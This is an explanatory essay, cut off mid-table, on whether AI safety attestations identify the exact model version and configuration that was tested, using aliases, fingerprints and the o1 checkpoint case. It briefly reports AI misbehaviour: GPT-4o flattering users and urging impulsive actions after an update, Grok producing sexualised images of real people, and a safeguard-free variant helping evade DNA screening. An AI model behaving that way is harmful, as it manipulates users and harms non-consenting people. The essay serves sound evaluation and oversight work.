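# Binding an AI evaluation attestation to the exact model and configuration tested

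## The parts of an AI system and the statements that certify tests of it

An evaluation attestation is a signed statement in which an AI model's developer or an outside evaluator reports the result of a named test on a named system. Such tests typically check whether a model can help a novice produce a pathogen, or whether it can break into a well-defended network. Regulators, customers and insurers read these statements, often without seeing the test. The statement is useful to them only if they can tell which system the evaluator tested and whether it is the one now in use.

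Binding an attestation to the exact system tested is difficult because what people call "a model" consists of parts that can change separately. The weights are the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes its output. The configuration is everything else that can change behaviour: the operator's standing instructions, the safeguards, the tools, the settings and the serving software. Most users see none of these parts, because they send text to a company's servers, where the model is identified by a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", and get text back.

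Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that ordinary software is easier to identify than a hosted model. A vulnerability notice lists the affected versions of a program, and a published version does not change. The name of a hosted model, by contrast, only directs a request to a service, and the operator assembles the configuration when the request arrives.

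### One request, step by step

A request to a hosted model includes a model name. Some names are aliases, which the operator can point to a newer version at any time. Others include a date, and the operator presents them as fixed. In spring 2026, OpenAI's alias "gpt-4o" pointed to the version dated August 2024. Ristea and Mavroudis could tell this from outside OpenAI because each answer came with a short string meant to identify the system that produced it, and the two names had 121 of these strings in common. Over two months of identical requests, every name in the study, including the dated ones, returned at least 37 different strings. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the string covers, so a new string does not necessarily mean new weights.

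Routing software then decides which version will answer and on which machines, sometimes based on the user's region, account or app. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version running in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which accompanied the update, distinguishes the two versions by month because they shared a public name. A ChatGPT user and a Codex user could therefore both send a question to "GPT-5.6 Sol" at the same time and reach different models.

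A route can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as cutting off long inputs. Under *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, testers do not attribute such failures to the model's weights. If they find before the test that a route cannot carry it, they record no score. If the route cuts a task short during the test, they count a failure, because a customer would experience the same one.

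The operator places a system prompt before the biologist's question. It contains standing instructions that users normally don't see, and it is probably the easiest part of the system to change. OpenAI uses the system prompt to tell a model operating a computer when it must stop and ask the user for confirmation. One reason the company gives in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is that it can update these rules rapidly when a problem turns up. Such an update doesn't require retraining or renaming the model.

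An input classifier, usually a smaller model, may check the question next. It screens for dangerous requests and blocks them or passes them on for closer checks. Classifiers, filters and monitors that run around the weights are system-level safeguards, which the operator can retune or switch off without changing the weights. In practice, the boundary between these safeguards and the model is a little blurry. For example, the classifiers OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing, and can stop an answer partway through.

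A refusal that the model learned in training is a model-level safeguard, and removing it generally means changing the weights. Changing weights takes more effort than editing a prompt, but a developer can do it without renaming the model. OpenAI kept the name "GPT-4o" when a training update in April 2025 made the model markedly more flattering, and again when it reversed the update within four days.

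OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 Instant on a set of deliberately difficult prompts about sexual content, where 1 means that no output broke the rules. The model scored 0.836 before its May 2026 update, 0.989 after it and 0.970 after another update in June. Its score on hateful content fell from 1.000 to 0.965 after the June update. OpenAI ran these tests with the system-level safeguards off, so the classifiers cannot explain the changes. OpenAI warns that the scores vary, so noise may explain some of the changes, but probably not all of the 0.153 rise after the May update.

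The same weights can also behave differently for different people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that lets the model refuse more broadly when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. A flagged user and an evaluator whose account is not flagged could then get different answers from the same weights. Behavior also depends on settings such as how randomly the software picks among likely next words, how precisely it stores the weights, and how long the model may reason before it answers. In the August document, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, which most users get, and dangerous capability at the highest, but reported both sets of scores under the name GPT-5.6 Sol.

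If the biologist's question calls for a literature search, the model writes a request for a search tool, and a program called a scaffold, or harness, runs the search and returns the results. A scaffold can also let the model work in steps and retry. For its hacking tests, OpenAI provides a Linux machine with common attack tools installed and a harness through which the model runs commands. If an operator adds a tool, replaces a search index or allows more retries, the model may complete tasks it failed before. This is partly why OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound.

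The last part is the output classifier, which checks the answer as it is sent to the user. OpenAI scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. The operator can change this classifier's threshold at any time, too.

Providers can make such changes in good faith. Ristea and Mavroudis attribute most of them to maintenance, safety fixes and managing computing capacity. A well-run service changes often, so a test result from last month may not describe the current version.

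### How one training run produces many models

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The developer then trains a late checkpoint further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Each of these stages produces more checkpoints, and a single checkpoint can be the starting point for several others.

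One branch leads to the launch candidate, the checkpoint and configuration that the developer intends to release. The developer may still train it further or change its safeguards before the release is final. Another branch leads to a helpful-only variant, which has no trained refusals. Evaluators use it to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. The released model descends from the launch candidate but may differ from it. Later updates produce new versions, often under the same name.

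A model's configuration can change between an evaluator's first findings and the model's release, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluator, which specialises in biological risk, got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. It found that a variant with the biological classifiers off rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI supplied updated launch-candidate configurations on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model went public on November 17. The October findings were accurate for a configuration that OpenAI had changed by the time of release.

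SecureBio says all the variants it tested have the same underlying checkpoint, including one without biological safeguards of either kind, which its report calls "railfree". If refusals come from the weights, a variant without them would ordinarily have different weights, so "same underlying checkpoint" may mean a shared ancestor. The phrase alone doesn't establish whether the weights are identical, and an evaluator can name its variants carefully and still leave that unclear.

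### System cards and attestations

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's training, testing and safeguards, usually on release day. The card for GPT-6 Astra covers refusals, resistance to attack, health advice, alignment, monitoring and dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on how the company uses the model internally. A card describes a model as of a certain date. OpenAI notes that the scores published at an older model's launch are for the version it evaluated then, while the comparison columns in a newer card may use later versions of that older model.

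Developers also revise the cards. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. It also published three descriptions of a smaller model, "GPT-6 Luna", in under six weeks. The first was an appendix added on the same day as the correction. The second, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), accompanied an update to the model on October 7. The third is an addendum dated October 29, which is listed in OpenAI's index of cards, *Deployment safety*.

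An attestation is narrower than a card. It needs a signer, a test, a system and a result. A developer can sign one about its own model, but readers have reason to discount it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how that has gone in other industries. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three jobs for outside evaluators: confirming the developer's own tests, applying independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. SecureBio mostly applied independent methods in its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, and SecureBio kept control of the methods.

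An evaluator whose methods are independent may still be unable to inspect the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send questions and read answers but cannot inspect the weights. They also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator working under these limits has to trust the developer about which checkpoint answered the questions, and so does everyone who later reads the attestation.

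Computer engineers use "attestation" in a different sense. Some processors can run a program inside a protected area and sign a message, called a hardware attestation report, stating which code and data that area contains. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how an operator could serve a model this way. The operator loads the weights and configuration into the protected area, the report ties a signing key to exactly that software, and the operator signs each answer with that key. A reader can then check which configuration produced an answer without seeing the weights. The report identifies what ran but contains no test result. A written attestation does contain a test result, but it often identifies what was tested only by a product name.

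### Why evaluators keep tests secret

Some tests are dangerous to publish. For example, a set of questions and answers about why dangerous laboratory work fails could partly serve as a manual for doing it. Publication also makes a test less reliable, since the questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep details confidential. Charnock and colleagues note that details of a company's classifiers could help attackers get around them, and that technical details of the model could help competitors. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential.

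One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how safeguards can affect a model's score. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, written with Gryphon Scientific and never published, on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. The threshold of concern is 80%, the experts' consensus score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, but the model refused or only partly answered many questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The model's real ability presumably lies somewhere between the two figures, so whether it is below the threshold depends on how refusals are treated, and therefore on the state of the safeguards during the test. OpenAI published both scores, but outsiders could not have worked out the second if it had published only the first.

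A reader who doubts the result of a public test can run the test on the current system, which answers the practical question whether or not the earlier evaluator tested the same system. If the test is secret, the reader has only the reported result and a description of the system it belongs to. Even assessors whom the developer trusts with the questions may struggle to replicate the result, because replication can require a near-identical version of the model, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes is often difficult to arrange. Even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds. For a secret test, the most basic condition is that the system has not changed since it was tested.

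### Model X

This invented case follows a pattern that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, in which an auditor tests a model before release and users later want to know whether the public version matches the one tested. A developer is about to launch a model under the name "Model X". An outside evaluator gets access through the developer's servers, runs an undisclosed test of dangerous biological knowledge, and signs one sentence: "Model X scored below the danger threshold on our undisclosed test." The evaluator is honest and competent, and the score is correct. Three months after the launch, a hospital group considering buying access reads the sentence.

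The low score applies to whatever system answered the evaluator's questions. That could have been the launch candidate with every classifier running, and the score might then reflect blocked answers more than missing knowledge. It could have been a helpful-only variant, which would make the same score much more reassuring. Or it could have been a checkpoint saved a month before launch, with more training still to come. The hospital group's requests to "Model X" may not reach any of these.

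## When a name identifies the system that was tested

The evaluator's sentence about Model X could mislead the hospital group if the score is wrong, or if the score is right but the group is using a different system. Ristea and Mavroudis (May 2026) give definitions that distinguish these two failures.

### Resolution, stability and bound claims

An identifier is a label such as a model name, a version number or a hash. A *resolution* is a map from identifiers to system configurations. A system configuration is the weights and everything else that may materially affect the behaviour under test. Some identifiers don't match any system, so the map also has a value for "no system". For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, gives December 1, 2026 as the shutdown date for "chatgpt-image-latest". After a shutdown, nobody can use the name to reach the model, even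 if an old claim about the model is still true.

An identifier is *stable* over a context if every request within that context reaches the same system configuration. In symbols, r(i; c) must be the same for every request c in the context C, where r is the resolution and i is the identifier. The context can be a period, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. A model name could be stable for customers in one country during March but not for customers worldwide over a year.

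A claim about the system named i, meant for use in context C, is *bound* if i is stable over C and leads to some system, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but a later reader has no procedure for finding that system from the name.

On this account, "the model has property P" makes two assertions:

- Some system configuration went through the evaluation and showed P.
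- When other people use the name, in the context where they rely on the claim, they reach that same system configuration.

Ristea and Mavroudis call the first assertion substantive and the second referential. A stable name guarantees only the referential assertion, since a name can identify the same system for ten years even if the original test was bad.

The definition of a bound claim seems to need one more condition, which is that the context must include the evaluator's requests as well as the customers'. Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint of Model X a month before launch, and the developer freezes a later version on launch day. The name is then stable for every customer and leads to a real system, so a claim about Model X counts as bound even though customers reach a different system from the one tested. The referential assertion rules this out because it requires customers to reach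 the system that the evaluator tested. The added condition is hard to meet for a test before release, when the evaluator uses a separate route and the public name may not exist yet. This mismatch occurred with OpenAI's o1, where some published safety results came from an earlier checkpoint than the released model.

### Model X in these terms

For the hospital group, the identifier is "Model X" and P is "scores below the danger threshold". The context is every request its staff will make during the contract, from their region and on their type of account. The evaluator can vouch for the score, but whether those requests will reach the system that was tested depends on what the developer does after the evaluation. By signing the statement, the evaluator nevertheless asserts both that the system scored below the threshold and that the hospital group's requests will reach it.

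The evaluator could write something safer: "The system that answered our requests between March 3 and March 10 scored below the danger threshold." This is almost certainly true, but the hospital group can do very little with it. A claim that covers a wider context is more useful, but the developer then has more opportunities to change the system while the claim is in force. Ristea and Mavroudis treat the right degree of stability as a design choice that depends on what people need the reference for, but they insist that a claim is unsound if its reference isn't stable over the context in which people will use it.

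The context can also include the company that runs the model. In June 2026 OpenAI made some of its models available through Amazon's cloud service, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers. Nothing suggests that Amazon's customers get different weights, but a host could compress a model to save money or add its own filters without changing the name customers see. The name alone therefore doesn't show that a claim about the model on one company's servers also holds on another's.

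An unstable name also makes disagreements hard to settle. Suppose a second evaluator repeats a test on Model X and gets a higher score. If the name is stable, either the original result was wrong or the two evaluators tested in different ways. If the name is unstable, the system may have changed, and neither evaluator can tell. A regulator likewise can't tell whether a certified system has changed since its audit. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the regulator can only repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything changed, or treat every interaction as possibly one with an uncertified system, and both options are burdensome.

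### What keeps an identifier stable

Ordinary computing has several ways of keeping an identifier attached to its object, some much stronger than others. Git, which most programmers use to record versions of their code, has three kinds of identifier, each with a different degree of stability.

| Identifier | What keeps it stable | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit hash | Git computes it from the content, so changed content gets a different hash | Someone can lose the content but can't swap it unnoticed |
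| Package name and version number | A registry keeps a record of which file they refer to | Someone removes the package |
| Digital Object Identifier (DOI), used for papers and datasets | Social and contractual commitments around a central registry | Someone breaks the commitments |
| Git tag, usually marking a release | Convention | A maintainer moves or deletes it |
| Git branch | Nothing, since it is meant to follow the newest version | It moves with every new commit |

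Only the commit hash is stable by construction, while the registry entry, the DOI and the tag depend on somebody keeping a promise. These promises are usually kept, but in 2016 the removal of a small package, left-pad, from the npm registry broke thousands of other programs. Programmers have since relied more on files that list the exact version of every component, and on hashes to check that a download is the expected one.

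Customers of a hosted model can't make that check, because they never receive the files. A developer can compute a hash of the weights, but the customer sees only a name. Either the developer promises that the name will keep referring to the same model, or the name is an alias that the developer can switch to a different one.

OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias for a model that changes. OpenAI released it on May 5, 2026 and announced new versions on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. Each time, OpenAI warned that it would regularly update the model behind the alias and recommended other models for serious use. An attestation about "chat-latest" would thus have referred to a new version roughly every six weeks.

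Other aliases rarely switch to a new version, which may make them riskier. A member of OpenAI's developer forum, replying to michael.gredenberg's *GPT-4o API Pricing is confusing* (2024), explained that "gpt-4o" still pointed to the May 2024 version and would switch to the August version on October 2. The member added that the August version had changes that could break existing applications. A developer who used the short name and didn't read the announcements would have changed models that day without editing any code.

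The usual advice is to use a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of an alias. Aliases worked about as well as they can in January 2026, when OpenAI moved several audio aliases to new versions and listed the dated names of the old ones for anyone who wanted to stay on them.

Dates are disappearing from the names, however. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind each ID stays constant for the ID's lifetime, and explains that IDs have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation. The promise doesn't cover the aliases that Anthropic accepts for some earlier models. A reader therefore has to know the provider's policy, rather than look for a date, to tell a fixed name from a movable one. The promise is also about "the underlying model", whereas a system configuration includes the classifiers and serving software too.

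OpenAI's pages are more confusing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for that model, says that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version" so that behaviour remains consistent. The only snapshot it lists is "gpt-6-astra", with no date. That name may well be fixed. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* gives the same assurance, and the only snapshot it lists is "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI describes that model elsewhere as pointing to whichever GPT-4o snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. An evaluator who relied on this assurance could have signed an attestation about an alias that moves between snapshots, believing that it named a fixed version.

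### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI's programming interface returns a short string called system_fingerprint with each answer, and this string looked like a better identifier than any name. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. According to the guide, the string changes when the user changes the request, or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which "may happen a few times a year". If the field worked like that, an evaluator could include the string in an attestation and a customer could look for it later.

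Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether a model name identifies the system that was tested. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement was a batch of 100 identical requests to one name, and each name got about two batches a day. They fixed the prompt, the random seed and the maximum answer length, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero. All the requests came from one American account at a stable network address. The variation in the fingerprints therefore came from OpenAI's side.

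| Model | Kind of name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Dated snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Dated snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Dated snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, no date | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 version | Dated snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, no date | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

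The most stable name was the GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024, but an evaluator who had recorded its most common fingerprint would have seen it in fewer than one in five answers. The dated names were somewhat more stable than their aliases, but 163 values in two months is far more than a few changes a year.

Some of this variety also appeared in much earlier models. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports two different fingerprints in four calls to the same model name, and another post in the thread reports up to half a dozen in a hundred identical calls. OpenAI probably runs each model on several differently configured groups of servers at once, so consecutive requests can reach different groups. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprints both rotate in this way and drift over time, but their totals cover the whole two months and don't separate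 the two effects.

The fingerprints aren't random, though. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six names, only two shared any fingerprints, and both consisted of an alias and a dated snapshot of the same model. The alias "gpt-4.1" shared 156 fingerprints with its April 2025 snapshot, which is 70% of the alias's set and 96% of the snapshot's. The three dated versions of GPT-4o shared none with one another. A customer with a long enough list of fingerprints could therefore probably use one to notice that a request had reached the wrong snapshot, but it wouldn't help confirm that the request had reached the same system configuration as the evaluator's.

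So the provider's own metadata is not a stable reference for a safety claim, even when the model has a dated name. The study counts fingerprints but doesn't compare the answers that came with them, so it doesn't show that the weights changed or that the model behaved differently. A request could get a new fingerprint because it went to a different kind of machine with the same weights. The study also covers only one provider and models from 2024 and 2025.

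The field may not matter for much longer. Ristea and Mavroudis note that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated and left it out of the newer Responses API. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through that API, so an evaluator who tests it as an agent gets no fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis propose two replacements, hardware attestation reports and regular probing of the model from outside.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

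The fingerprint study leaves open whether anything important changed. An important change clearly did occur when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first tried the update on a small number of users, then began the general rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

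In under a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to at least three system configurations: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a different system prompt. During the trial, the rollout and the rollback, different people got different configurations under that name at the same time. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name since the launch in May 2024.

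Suppose an evaluator had certified on April 23 that GPT-4o does not urge people towards impulsive actions. By the weekend, ChatGPT users could not have relied on that certificate because OpenAI had updated the model, and they could not have told this from the name. Ristea and Mavroudis say the update made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. By their own definitions, "unbound" would be more accurate, since the earlier results could still be true of the earlier version. OpenAI describes this as an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so an evaluator who had tested a dated snapshot through the API, and made claims only about that snapshot, was likely unaffected.

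### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available both inside the social network X and as a separate app. On December 31, 2025, users began flooding it with requests to undress people in real photographs, including photographs of children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and dates X's first restriction to January 8.

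After that, Grok's behavior depended on where and how it was used. *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that on January 9 most users of X needed a paid subscription to generate images, but the separate app still made them for anyone. On January 14 X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes another measure from the same statement, under which X now blocked the generation of such images of real people only in jurisdictions where they are illegal. The statement "Grok does not undress people in photographs" could therefore be true of Grok's account on X but false of the app, and whether it was true could also depend on the country.

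Nine reporters then tried Grok. It still produced sexualised images of people, in some cases after the reporters had warned that the subjects did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes, however, that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images.

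Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is unclear which version of the model produced the offending images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. They conclude that this effectively broke the audit trail for regulators, which may overstate the harm to enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an inquiry into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of putting "Grok's functionalities" into its service. X has that duty whichever weights were running, so the Commission can pursue most of its case without a version number. It would need one to check a claim that X had fixed the problem.

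The Commission has a different difficulty, which is deciding what the name covers. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, finds that Grok comes in three variants and argues that each is either part of X's own service or a related system. Yet X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the Act. A company can keep a product out of an assessment by defining the assessed service to exclude it, even if the product's name always means the same thing.

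### The problem of grain

These definitions depend on people being able to tell when two systems are the same, which philosophers would call a question of identity conditions. An evaluator has to decide how small a difference makes a different system.

Under the finest-grained definition, any change to any server makes a new system configuration. If each fingerprint stands for one configuration, the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 was 163 systems in two months, and an attestation about the most common one would cover 8.4% of the answers. A sixty-question test run over an afternoon would probably reach several of these systems, so no single system would have produced the score. Under this definition, the evaluator can't make even the substantive assertion, let alone the referential one.

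Requiring identical answers instead of identical servers doesn't help. In the demonstration OpenAI published with the fingerprint, five requests with the same seed and fingerprint, at zero temperature, returned four different texts. Small numerical differences in the computation can change a word, which alters everything after it.

The coarsest way to identify a system is by its name alone. GPT-4o would then count as one system before, during and after the sycophancy update, and "chat-latest" would count as one system since May. Every claim about a model still in service would be bound, but the binding would give the reader no reason to expect the tested behaviour.

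Any useful level of detail lies somewhere between these, and theory only partly helps in finding it. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) considers how people usually identify artifacts: by their purpose, how they work and the normal arrangement of their parts. This is adequate for electric kettles, which vary little, but AI systems with the same purpose can work in quite different ways and typically have no normal arrangement of parts to compare against.

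*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the components. These definitions suggest sorting evaluation claims by whether they are about the model or the system. A claim about what the weights can do would be about the model, and would still apply after a new input filter was added. A claim that users can't get dangerous answers would be about the system, so it would not carry over to a version with a new filter. This distinction helps, but it doesn't settle how much a model or system can change before it should count as a new one. By the strict definition, even one more training step produces a new model, because it changes the parameters.

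Companies also differ in when they give a model a new name. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through five rounds of retraining. Anthropic uses two names for what may be one set of weights. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as having Fable 5's capabilities without the safety classifiers. Results from a test of Fable 5's knowledge of pathogens might well hold for Mythos 5, but results on how often Fable 5 blocks dangerous questions would not. In November 2026 OpenAI released "gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare", which pairs a model with a harness for clinical questions. A hospital group that bought it would have to work out which of the published results for GPT-6.2 Astra still applied.

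An attestation can identify the tested system at more than one level of detail. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running AI system an identifier and a set of attributes, and allows the level of detail to vary from system to system. With enough attributes, a reader could ignore the differences that don't matter for a particular claim, but would still have to know which differences those are.

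### Who decides what is "materially different"

Ristea and Mavroudis briefly answer the question of how finely to distinguish configurations. They call a name unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, and stable only when it leads to "the same configuration" every time. A name that leads to 163 trivially different groups of servers would be neither stable nor unstable, unless "the same" means "not materially different". They probably intend this meaning, because they also limit the relevant configurations to those that matter for some class of security claims.

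On this reading, how finely a name must distinguish between systems depends on the claim, which seems right. A new image encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers for the model, is material to a claim about reading X-rays but not to one about answering written questions on toxins. The same name could therefore be stable over a given period for the toxin claim but not for the X-ray claim.

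Finding out whether a change was material is difficult. The obvious method is to rerun the test and see whether the result changes, but binding a claim to a system was meant to let people rely on the old result without repeating the test. If only a new test can establish that the system is still "the same", the question of which system the claim refers to has become the question of whether the claim is true of the current system.

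Alternatively, an evaluator could judge by the kind of change, ruling in advance that new weights, a new system prompt or a new classifier threshold always counts and that a faster server never does. Anyone with a record of the changes could apply this rule without seeing the test. It would raise many false alarms, since most prompt edits don't affect a model's knowledge of pathogens. It would also miss some real changes, because a server update that is meant to be neutral can contain a bug.

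Small changes can also add up. Suppose an evaluator treats a difference of up to two percentage points as immaterial, and the developer makes ten updates that each raise the score by two points. No version differs materially from the one before it, yet the last scores twenty points above the version in the attestation. Each update therefore has to be compared with the tested system, not with the previous version. Changes can also combine in ways that testing them one by one doesn't reveal. OpenAI thinks this may have happened with GPT-4o, where several modifications each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model sycophantic.

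In practice the provider decides. OpenAI gave three different verdicts on changes to its models in 2026, all of which it made without changing a name:

- On February 3 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the model and its weights were unchanged.
- On March 13 it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, said that some image tasks might improve, and told developers that they needed to take no action.
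- On September 25 it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and recommended that people who use images rerun their evaluations.

The September notice is a good model of how to do this because it ties the advice to a use and lets readers infer that image results from the first three days may be out of date. Outsiders can't check the verdicts, which may all have been correct, but OpenAI has misjudged a change before. It did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because, by its own account, it expected the update to be fairly subtle. Its evaluations had generally looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI afterwards committed to announcing even subtle updates.

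The law leaves the decision to providers. Ristea and Mavroudis describe California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", a phrase that raises the same question as "materially different". They also observe that the EU's AI Act assumes an audit stays informative until somebody declares a change. In both cases, the developer is normally the first to know about a change.

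A secret test makes a sound decision even harder. Suppose that, a month after launch, the developer of Model X fixes a bug in its image encoder and tells customers that they don't need to do anything. The developer has never seen the evaluator's questions, so it doesn't know that a third of them include photographs of laboratory equipment. The evaluator would immediately see that the fix matters, but its contract ended before the launch and nobody sends it the notices. The hospital group gets the notice but can't tell that the fix is relevant to the attestation.

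## Safety reports that tested a checkpoint other than the released model

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024, and published its system card the same day. Most of the card's results on dangerous capabilities came from an earlier checkpoint, so the mismatch existed at launch, whereas the hospital group in the Model X example might lose track of the tested system after an update. The card contained hints of this, but OpenAI didn't name the two checkpoints until two weeks later, after critics had worked out part of what happened and got another part wrong.

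### Why o1 looked worse than its predecessor

The dangerous-capability tests in OpenAI's *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk. At the time, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The policy allowed release only if a model's rating with safeguards was Medium or below. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for weapons and persuasion, and Low for hacking and autonomy.

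Some of the scores behind these ratings were lower for o1 than for o1-preview, an earlier and supposedly weaker model that OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred puzzles from hacking competitions, with twelve attempts at each. It solved 46% of the high-school puzzles, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

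Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) reproduces the exchange that followed. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, and guessed that it had compressed the weights too far or cut the model's thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the release version, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Roon wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better, but said it had not redone the tests because rapid progress meant writing more and more system cards, and because the tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do.

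This defence seems backwards. Advertising a model with scores from an older, weaker checkpoint only undersells the product, but using those scores to certify the model as safe may expose the public to a risk that nobody measured. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made roughly this complaint about OpenAI, which had tested a substantially worse model, labelled the results "o1", and published them alongside o1 in a document meant to check o1 for dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft on December 11 and had received no substantive reply two days later.

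Mowshowitz made an exception for the card's tests by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR's results were more impressive. With software adapted to the model, o1 did about as well on multi-step computer tasks as people who had two hours for each. Mowshowitz therefore presumed that METR had tested the finished o1. METR corrected him, saying that it too had tested an earlier checkpoint, and had not tested the released o1 or o1 pro, a version that uses more computation on each answer.

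### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI had already stated in the card on December 5 that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1", so METR's correction should not have been news. Mowshowitz also asked why OpenAI had not found time to state in the card that it wasn't up to date. OpenAI had come close to doing so, but in a place most readers would not look. At the end of its introduction to the Preparedness tests, it described the tested model as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning an almost finished model that had already had its safety training.

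OpenAI warned more prominently, near the front of the card, that figures for the production model "may vary slightly". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers o1-preview, so few readers would have taken it as new information about o1. Elsewhere OpenAI mentioned "a final sweep before model launch", which a reader could easily take for a test of the launched model.

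On December 19 OpenAI added a section on the scope of testing to the card. In the web version with that section, OpenAI (2024) names two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release", and assigns the tests to one or the other.

| Tests | What OpenAI disclosed on December 5 | Checkpoint named on December 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias | Production figures may vary slightly | o1-dec5-release |
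| Safety of the model's written reasoning | Some tests used o1-preview's outputs | o1-dec5-release |
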